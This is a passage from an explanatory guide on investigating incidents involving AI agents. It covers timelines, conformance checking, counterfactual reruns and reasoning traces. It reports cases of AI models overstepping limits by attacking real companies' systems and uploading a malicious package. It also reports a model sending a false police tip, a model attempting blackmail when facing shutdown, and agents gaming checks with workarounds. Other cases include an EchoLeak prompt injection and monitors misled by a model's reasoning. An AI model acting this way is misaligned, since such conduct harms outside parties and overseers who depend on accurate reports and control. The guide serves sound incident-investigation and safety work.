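Janssen concludes that a record also needs to classify events in the terms of the question, such as "protected data" or "external address", and to include the relation the answer depends on, such as which file a message drew on or whether an approval was still valid.

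The logic is sound, but its practical importance depends on how many real logs are this plain. Janssen defines the plain log as one that lacks the necessary information, so by definition it can't supply the answers. He acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if the records companies already keep contained this information. To test this, he plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of information, but he has not yet reported results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and likewise concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It treats permissions as a separate kind of content, because a record of which agents interacted does not show what they were allowed to do.

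Full transcripts can contain much more than a plain log. The transcripts from OpenAI included the agents' instructions, so the investigators could tell that Hugging Face was not an approved target. The argument applies more strongly to the log of a payment system or mail server, which normally contains only requests and results.

A stricter assumption is that a record must settle the answer with certainty. Janssen says that a plain log can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding. In practice, investigators combine several sources, and civil courts commonly decide which account is more probable. If one agent read the confidential files and another wrote to the trading desk two minutes before an unusual trade, the log is evidence of a leak, though not proof. An investigator could also check a separate register to see which files were protected. The argument is therefore best understood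 as a test of all the evidence together, not of each log.

Janssen also treats whether a person could have intervened as a plain fact. OpenAI's records show that more than five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs. The two times don't show who saw the alert or whether that person was allowed to stop a run, though duty rosters and written authority might. How long a competent person would have needed to understand the alert is a judgement that no record can settle alone.

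*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, but does not specify which records the investigation should be based on. A company could keep the required logs and still be unable to show whether an agent had valid authority.

Whether authority was valid is usually a matter of fact, but proving it can depend on several of the six qualities. If a manager withdrew an approval at 14:00 and the estimated time of the payment is 14:02, an error of three minutes could mean that the payment came before the withdrawal. To show that nobody had approved the payment, an investigator needs a complete log of approvals. In one of Zhao's examples, which concerns an email, the firm had lost an hour of that log while moving its data. The lost hour might have included an approval, so Zhao would record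 the email as "undecidable", name the lost log as the reason, and report its loss as a separate failing.

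## Comparing what was done with what was approved, step by step

Once investigators know how far they can trust each record, they can compare what the agent did with what someone had approved. The work has eight steps, and a mistake in an early one carries over into the rest:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Fix the period to examine.
3. Join the records into one timeline.
4. Rebuild the authorization in force at each moment.
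5. Align the timeline with the approved procedure.
6. Classify each deviation.
7. Compare the run with ordinary, successful ones.
8. Search for the same behaviour elsewhere.

### Preparing the evidence

Repairing an agent after an incident can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Suppose the online shop's refund agent has a stored note that recommends splitting payments. Clearing the agent's memory would end the splits but also delete the best evidence of their cause, so the engineer should first copy the memory, prompts, settings and logs. If the agent is still doing harm, the engineer should stop it before copying anything. Revoking its credentials will often stop the harm and leave everything else unchanged.

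The harm that brings an incident to light is often not the first deviation. Hugging Face's timeline of the July break-in, for example, began two months after OpenAI's agents had first left each other notes. Investigators should move the start of the period back until they reach a stretch without the behaviour, and that stretch has to be long enough to mean something. In the first month of the shop's figures, the agent split 4 of 2,000 claims. At that rate, the chance of finding no split among 500 claims, about a week's work, is

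$$0.998^{500} \approx 0.37.$$

A week without splits is weak evidence that the practice had not yet begun. If it had begun, the chance of seeing no splits would fall to about 2% over a whole month.

The transcript, the payment log and the approval records each have their own clock. Investigators should match entries by a shared identifier, such as a claim number, where there is one, and use times only to put events in order. An event that appears in two logs shows how far their clocks differ. If the same refund is logged at 14:02 in the transcript and 13:59 in the payment log, every comparison between them needs a correction of about three minutes. Time zones cause larger errors. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an AI model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. In UTC, the standard time that many servers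 use, that was 03:27 on 19 July, so a search of only the 18 July transcripts on a server using UTC would have missed it.

Raw transcripts are too long to serve as a timeline. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and that raw agent logs have no common format. A workable timeline has one line for each action, with a reference to the original record. Investigators should be cautious about leaving anything out until they know what the agent was authorized to do. For example, a customer's remark that the lamp works after all may look like small talk, but it could affect whether the claim was still open when the agent paid.

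The investigator then enters, next to each action, the approval that covered it at that moment, with its purpose, its limits and the person who gave it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude, the company's AI model, had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Claude broke into the systems of real companies. The prompts had not limited where it could look for the flag, so an investigator who skipped this step and read only the prompts might conclude that any system Claude could reach was in scope. But those companies had not agreed to take part, and Anthropic had no power to authorize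 an attack on them.

The prompts gave a false description of the environment instead of setting a limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks its testing partners to list the permitted targets in every prompt and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Such an instruction still applies if someone has set up the environment wrongly, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the investigator has to work out the limit from other documents.

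### Aligning the log with the approved path

Conformance checking comes from process mining, the study of how organisations work from the event logs of their software. It pairs the steps in a log with the steps of an approved procedure, in order. A step in the log without a partner is extra, and a step in the procedure without a partner is missing. In the simplest version, each of these costs 1. Software looks for the pairing with the lowest total cost, called the best alignment. In the worst alignment nothing has a partner, so every step in the log is extra and every step in the procedure is missing. The result is a score called fitness:

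$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst alignment}}.$$

A log that follows the procedure exactly scores 1, and a log that has no step in common with it scores 0.

Suppose a customer of the online shop claims $300 for a broken mirror. The approved path for claims over $200 has six steps, but the log of this claim has only five.

| Approved path | Log | Result |
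|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read ticket | Match |
| Check order | Check order | Match |
| Check photo | – | Missing |
| Get approval | – | Missing |
| Refund | Refund ($150) | Match |
| – | Refund ($150) | Extra |
| Write note | Write note | Match |

Two steps are missing and one is extra, so the best alignment costs 3. The worst costs $5 + 6 = 11$, which gives

$$1 - \frac{3}{11} \approx 0.73.$$

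The payment system had accepted both refunds, as it had with the lamp. Wang and colleagues sort methods of analysing agent logs partly by how much context each method uses, from a single step to a whole run. Only a method that covers the whole run can detect the split.

The table marks the second refund as extra, but an alignment that marked the first as extra would score equally well. The alignment therefore doesn't show that the first refund was authorized. Neither refund was authorized, because nobody had approved the claim.

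Before aligning anything, the investigator has to decide which events belong together as a group, which process mining calls a case. In the earlier claim for a $300 lamp, the agent checked the photo before it paid $150 twice. If the investigator makes each payment a case, the software compares each one with the shorter procedure for claims up to $200, which requires no approval, and both payments score 1. If the whole claim is the case, the approval is missing and one refund is extra, so the score is $1 - 2/12 \approx 0.83$. Letting the software group events by payment number repeats the payment system's mistake of treating each payment separately.

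Alignment also catches steps done in the wrong order. Suppose a team leader approved the mirror claim an hour after the agent had paid it. Someone with a checklist would mark the approval as done, but the alignment would show one approval missing before the refund and an extra one after it.

### What the score can hide

Fitness weights all steps equally. If the agent followed the approved path on a claim but read the ticket four times instead of once, the three extra steps would give a score of $1 - 3/15 = 0.80$. That is lower than the 0.83 for the lamp, where the agent paid $300 without the required approval.

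Investigators can correct this by giving steps different weights. If a missing approval has a weight of 10 and everything else still has a weight of 1, the lamp claim falls to $1 - 11/21 \approx 0.48$ and the claim with the rereading rises to $1 - 3/24 \approx 0.88$. The weights are judgement calls, so investigators should set them before they see any scores. Even then, a long run with hundreds of correct steps can contain one disastrous action and score close to 1. Fitness is useful for picking out odd runs from thousands, but a finding about a single run should list each of its deviations.

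A step can also match the approved one and still be wrong. A refund to the wrong customer would match "refund" unless the log entry includes the customer. *AgentLTL* (2026), which adapts conformance checking to agents that use tools, therefore ties each tool call to the specific things it acts on. It also illustrates why the result alone isn't enough to judge a run. Two runs of an agent that answers questions about code had the same prompt and gave the same answer, but one had retrieved nothing to base it on.

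The shop can write down an approved path because refunds are routine, but most of the work that people give agents has no such path. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), which also applies process mining to agents, points out that an agent's process emerges from the model's decisions rather than existing beforehand. A coding agent may be able to fix a bug in a hundred acceptable ways, and an alignment with any one of them would count the others as deviations.

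For such work, investigators can write rules that every acceptable run has to satisfy. *AgentLTL* builds on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In that notation, the approval rule for a large claim is

$$(\neg\,\text{refund})\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{approval},$$

which means that no refund may occur until an approval has, and that without an approval there may be no refund at all. The agent can otherwise do the job in any order it likes. The difficulty lies in translating a policy into such rules. Someone still has to decide, for instance, whether a team leader's "looks fine" in a chat counts as an approval.

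A limit on targets works the same way. Anthropic's exercises prescribed no method for finding the flag, so an investigator has no approved path to compare with, but can still check whether each system Claude contacted belonged to the exercise. In one incident, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets online before it broke into a company's application. This check would have flagged the first real system it scanned, if someone had a list of the exercise's machines.

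Checking an agent's steps only against its written rules can miss deviations that nobody thought to forbid. The model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to the company's report, as quoted by ABC News, the instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but not from filling in and sending forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to claim that it had seen someone matching the description. Software that checked the run against those instructions might well have found no violation. The tip still deviated from what Anthropic had approved, which was harmless example tasks, because a false statement to the police could have misled detectives and hurt a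 victim's family.

### Classifying a deviation

When an alignment marks a step as missing, we know only that the log doesn't contain it. An investigation of the photo check missing from the log for the mirror claim could reach at least five findings.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What the investigator does |
|---|---|---|
| The log is incomplete | The photo service's own log shows that the agent opened the image | Corrects the timeline and aligns again |
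| Someone made an exception | A person entitled to waive the check did so before the refund | Records the step as authorized |
| Nobody could follow the rule | The photo service was down, and the policy offered no alternative | Records a deviation, and a fault in the policy |
| The agent skipped the check | The photo was available and nobody had waived the check | Records a deviation and looks for the reason |
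| Undetermined | The photo service has deleted its log | Names the missing record and whoever should have kept it |

Without this step, an investigation produces only a count of mismatches. That count depends heavily on how detailed the local rules are, as it did in the study of infusions in English hospitals.

The investigator should also record what each missing step was meant to prevent and what happened without it. If the mirror really was broken, the shop lost nothing by skipping the photo check, but skipping it on a hundred claims in a row would encourage fraud.

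Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the false tip, classifies its cases by what the model did. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. These four categories are useful to an engineer who wants to block such actions, but less useful for deciding what went wrong, because one category can include both a model that broke a clear instruction and a model that had no instruction on the point.

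### Comparison with ordinary runs

An investigator who finds that an agent skipped a photo check in a bad run also has to find out how often it skips the check when nothing bad happens. Suppose an audit shows that ten refunds over $200 went to fraudsters, and that the agent skipped the photo check in nine of them. It also skipped the check in 60 of 300 large refunds that the audit found to be correct. Skipping was therefore $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times as common in the fraud cases, which makes it worth pursuing as a cause. If the agent had also failed to write a note in half of each group, the missing notes would not help explain the fraud. An investigator who read only the ten fraud cases would probably have reported both omissions.

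The ordinary runs have to resemble the bad ones in relevant respects, such as the size of the claim, the month and the version of the model. Somebody also has to decide which runs were successful, and the agent's closing message is a poor guide. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) combined the logs of an access-control agent's runs into one picture of its workflow, then grouped the final answers by their wording. One group contained 58 answers that allowed access unless a request was both unauthorized and untrusted. Another contained 37 apologies and refusals, and three answers resembled no others. Nobody had marked the correct answers beforehand, so a user chose the group of 58 as the desirable outcome, and the analysis set the three odd answers aside as negligible. An investigator should read those three first, because a rare failure is likely to be among them, although setting them aside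 is reasonable when the aim is to improve an agent's usual performance.

The comparison can show that a deviation is unlikely to explain the harm, but the deviation is still unauthorized. If the agent skips approval on every large claim, the missing approval doesn't distinguish the mirror claim from the other large claims. But the approval rule has stopped working, and the shop has many more payments to examine.

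### Searching for the same behaviour: Anthropic's review

An agent that has done something once may have done it before, and other agents with the same model or scaffold may be doing it too. The most extensive search so far in public view is Anthropic's. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to look for anything similar in 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which, it believed, Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents:

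- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's systems.
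- An internal research model, also unable to reach its target, carried out the scan of 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the three companies on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered those cases.

Six bad runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, spot checks are nearly useless. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company does not give the size of the sample, but if it had been a random 1%, the chance of its containing even one of the six runs would have been

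$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.06.$$

Even with a 10% sample, the chance would have been slightly less than half. The rate also probably understates how often these models attack real systems when a task is blocked, because the 141,006 runs presumably include many in which the agent could reach its target and had no reason to look elsewhere.

According to Anthropic, the AI agents it used for the first search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas the earliest of the first three was from April. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because the search had left out the transcripts that contained it.

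SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented this. It then went out to the internet and broke into another organisation's system, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

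In three of the four incidents, the agent attacked a real system after failing to reach the intended one. So besides looking for break-ins, investigators can look for runs in which the target was unreachable and check what the agent did next. This search would also turn up near misses.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

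Finding all four incidents was a good but small test of the search. A search that detects a share $p$ of such incidents will find all four known ones with probability $p^4$, so even one that detects only 47% would pass about one time in 20. The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like. A harder test would be to insert altered copies of the incidents, with different targets and wording, and count how many the search finds.

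Searches on this scale also create pressure to ignore alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 920 false alarms to read. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold for flagging, which makes the search miss more real cases. In a separate review of its training tasks, Anthropic also found that staff had dismissed some correctly flagged tasks as false alarms.

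A search that relies on a model's own reasoning can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic later acknowledged that its first report had also trusted such statements too much. The network addresses in the tool calls did point to real systems, which is a good reason to search for actions first and read the reasoning afterwards.

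Even 481 million transcripts cover only part of what a model does. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. When a model misbehaves in one place, everyone who runs it has to search their own records.

### The lesser cases and the false tip

Anthropic looked for the most serious incidents first, and only later for cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites in ways nobody intended. The later search led to the October report, which says the cases had minimal real-world impact, although some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

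The order of the search helps explain why the false tip took so long to find. Claude submitted it on 18 July, five days before the review began. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and no detective received it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

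It was reasonable for Anthropic to look for break-ins before web forms, but the nine days it took to tell the police after finding the tip are harder to defend. In July, it had begun notifying the companies affected by the break-ins three days after identifying the incidents. A false statement in a murder case can do damage for as long as the police believe it, and Anthropic could not have known that the tip had gone to spam.

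Anyone who publishes the results of a search should state how many records it covered, how they were chosen, and how many known cases it missed. Anthropic's September assessment largely does this. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the Philadelphia tip was a rare event or one of many forms that Claude filled in with invented information. At the time of the report, Anthropic was still examining a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, along with its staff's own use of Claude.

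## Finding out why the agent did it

Suppose the online shop's investigator has found that the refund agent paid a $300 claim in two parts and that nobody had waived the approval rule. The agent may have misread the policy's $200 limit as applying to each payment. It may have recognized that the claim needed approval and gone ahead anyway. Or something in its input, such as a stored note that recommends splitting payments, may have influenced it.

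The right repair depends on the cause. A clearer sentence in the system prompt can correct a misunderstanding, but an agent that already knew the rule may ignore the new wording too. In that case, the shop needs a control that works without the agent's cooperation, such as a payment system that adds up all refunds on a claim. If a note steered the agent, the shop has to delete it and find out how it got into the agent's memory.

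*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI models, gives the example of an agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for user approval should be enough. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew the action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway. Since many people use "misalignment" more broadly, "knowing violation" is a clearer name for the latter.

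A note that steers the refund agent might cause it to misread the policy, or might give it an excuse to ignore a policy it had read correctly. An investigator who finds the note still has to ask how the agent interpreted it.

### Where causes can lie

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Possible causes of the split refund |
|---|---|---|
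| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | Training rewarded the agent for closing claims quickly |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The approval tool timed out, or a note recommended splitting |
| Cognitive errors | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent overlooked the claim total, misread the limit, put speed above the rule, or sent a payment twice |

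Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. Even the developer can have trouble identifying system factors. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this.

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was a scaffold that neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped confidential data from reaching an outsider. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox Copilot could read. As for the cognitive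 error, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

The email clearly steered Copilot, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Copilot misunderstood where the commands came from. Training it to recognize hidden commands would help only if it had misunderstood. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning trace and the change history of Copilot's defences. Their scheme is a good source of hypotheses, but investigators need other methods to choose between them.

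### Testing an explanation by running the agent again

Model forensics is one method for finding out why an agent acted as it did. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that tests it on six simulated tasks, describes two steps. Investigators first read the reasoning trace to form hypotheses about what drove the behaviour. They then derive a prediction from each hypothesis and test it, usually by changing something in the prompt or the environment and running the agent again. This kind of rerun, called a counterfactual rerun, requires a saved copy of the agent's situation.

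Because a model's output varies, investigators have to run both the original and the edited situation many times. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p_0$ of the original runs and $p_1$ of the edited ones, the effect of the change is $p_0 - p_1$. Suppose the refund agent splits the claim in 60 of 100 reruns with the note in its memory and in 5 of 100 without it. The note then raises the rate of splitting by 55 percentage points, which makes it the leading candidate for the cause.

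These reruns measure how the note affects the chance of a split, but they cannot show that the note caused the split in the original run, because the agent sometimes splits a claim without it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a common procedure for investigating AI incidents, cites earlier work that describes the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened.

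### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes a case study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked the model to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming error, to a software library. They also asked it to then add a small marker file and commit it (record the change in the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or violate the prompt by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

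In its reasoning, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also produced justifications, such as that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested three explanations:

- **The model was avoiding effort.** If so, it should use fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly.
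- **It thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone.** If so, it should sometimes say this when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
- **It knew the user would disapprove.** If so, it should try to hide the workaround. The researchers let it choose the scope of a later review, with a narrow option that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. The model did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

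The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence that the model knowingly acted against the user's wishes. They are less sure of the second conclusion. The model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of scope, or known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide what it did. The last possibility leaves a serious gap, because a test for concealment can't detect an agent that breaks rules openly.

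An operator can still act on this result. The workaround violated the prompt, so it was a deviation regardless of what the model thought the user wanted. Its frequency depended on the effort required, so the operator should expect similar shortcuts wherever the proper way is long and tedious, and check the work there.

The same model behaved differently when the researchers asked it to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but stopped when the scaffold made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attribute the original behaviour to poor judgement. That is plausible, but a model that was cheating knowingly might also stop if it had to declare the risk every turn. Requiring the statement solved the problem in either case, but deliberate cheating might return once the requirement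 was removed.

### One line in a prompt

Rerunning a test with different wording can show that the original wording produced much of the behaviour the test was meant to reveal. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude tried to blackmail an executive after reading that he was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports results from Hopman and colleagues, who also studied models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. Their prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

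Changing one line that doesn't mention blackmail cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the 86% is poor evidence of what the model would do in an ordinary office. The line cannot explain the remaining 18%. The essay cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail, which counts against the obvious explanation that the model wants to survive.

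The effect of changing one factor can also depend on which others are present. Aditya and Gerson, who did earlier case studies in model forensics, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the file reduced this to 35%, and also removing several other concerns reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several stronger factors.

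An investigator of the refund agent could easily miss such a combination. If the stored note and a slow approval queue are each enough to make the agent split a claim, it will still split claims when only one is removed, so testing them separately would make both seem irrelevant. The investigator might also delete the note but overlook a summary that repeats it. Or they might delete a whole page of notes, including a reminder of the $200 limit, and the agent would keep splitting claims for a new reason.

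### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic changed its account of why Claude had attacked real companies during hacking exercises. In its first report, published on 30 July, Anthropic noted that the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. The models had therefore mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, and Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

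The evidence for why the models acted as they did was mainly what they had written. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public registry PyPI, reasoned early on that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026.

By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In its September assessment, it accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

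If a false belief had caused the attacks, evidence against that belief should have stopped them. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcripts just before the harmful actions, ran the models from those points, and counted how often they still took those actions.

| Model and situation | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | None | About 45% |
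| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, after finding a real company with its target's name | None | 69% |
| | A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

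Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about its authorization. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, 89% of its answers described the company as real and 75% described its access to the system as authorized. Evidence that access was forbidden therefore made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not. The mistake was avoidable, because when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model's answers always acknowledged that it had none. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented this attack.

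Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead just as often. That is strong evidence against the July explanation. In the explanation's favor, the model did stop using the original route when told outright that the host was real, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic's word "recklessness" is probably the best description, because the model went ahead when it had reason to think the harm might be real and mostly stopped only when there was no doubt.

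Anthropic also argues that Mythos 5 read the evidence with a bias. It showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so after only 1% of its actions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign it encounters is ten times as likely on the real internet. One sign still leaves a simulation about ten times as likely. After three independent signs, the odds in favour of the real internet are

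$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10^3 \approx 10.$$

The prompt can explain why Mythos 5 discounted the first few signs, but not why it kept doing so for more than a thousand actions. The signs would not be independent if someone had built a thorough replica of the internet, but the model should have tested that possibility, and it never did so systematically.

Whether Mythos 5 seemed to know that its actions might affect real systems also depended on when it was asked. Shortly after it committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published the package, almost none did. An investigator who questioned the model only about the moment of publication would have found what looked like a sincere mistake. The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared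 with 13% otherwise.

The experiments also suggest which fixes would work. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An instruction can therefore become much less effective as the agent keeps working. For a run of 1,800 actions, the operator also needs a network block that doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

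In the third case, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. But when it later reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The original run may have been a lucky exception, which nobody could have learned by reading the transcript. In a further experiment, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone, so having that option might have prevented the attack.

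Reruns can show what in the situation mattered, but not why the model had such tendencies. To find out why, Anthropic examined the model's training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task, and one without them. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. Further training with a broader set of these exercises produced less biased reasoning, although Anthropic found no single root cause.

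All these results have limits. Most reruns started partway through a run, so the models may partly have been continuing earlier misbehaviour. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check them all. In new, fully simulated tests, models took severely harmful actions only when they considered the situation fake in some way. Because the situations were fake, those tests can't show what the same models would do if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

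### The reasoning trace as testimony

Anthropic's first explanation failed because it relied on the reasoning trace, but most good explanations also start there. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Although this looked like deception to protect the company, the reasoning showed that the model had taken the material for an attempt to manipulate it. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training that taught the model to ignore such attempts. Without the trace, an investigator might never have thought to test that explanation.

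*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that even if a tool could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour, an investigator would still need to know which questions to ask. At present, investigators find those questions mainly by reading the model's reasoning.

A trace can still be incomplete or misleading. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for warning investors, but the one it cited most often was not the ethical content that influenced it most. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that some reckless actions were wrong as it took them. Developers can also accidentally make traces less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

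A misleading reasoning trace may be worse for a monitor than no trace. The monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results. The reasoning was useful in the research model's case, where the same monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it noticed.

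An investigator should therefore treat the trace as useful but possibly biased evidence. It can contain facts available nowhere else, and a statement that counts against the model, such as Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package would be wrong, deserves more weight than an excuse. Any claim about motive in the trace needs a test that doesn't rely on the model's own words. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that investigators will also need other ways to form hypotheses if future models reason less openly or stop reasoning in words.

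Researchers can also look for signs of a belief inside the model. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

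### Is motive the wrong question?

One objection to looking for an agent's motives is that a machine has none. A motive implies a single mind with stable wishes, but a model may process a situation in several ways at once. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how one part of a network could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. The question of what such a model "really" believed may have no answer. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers when pressed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. On this view, engineers should find out which inputs produce the harmful behaviour and block them, without trying to explain the model's psychology.

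The essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of settings. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Saying that Kimi K2 Thinking avoids effort is useful because it lets an engineer predict more workarounds when there are more errors to fix, and shortcuts in other tedious tasks, neither of which could be predicted from a list of bad inputs alone.

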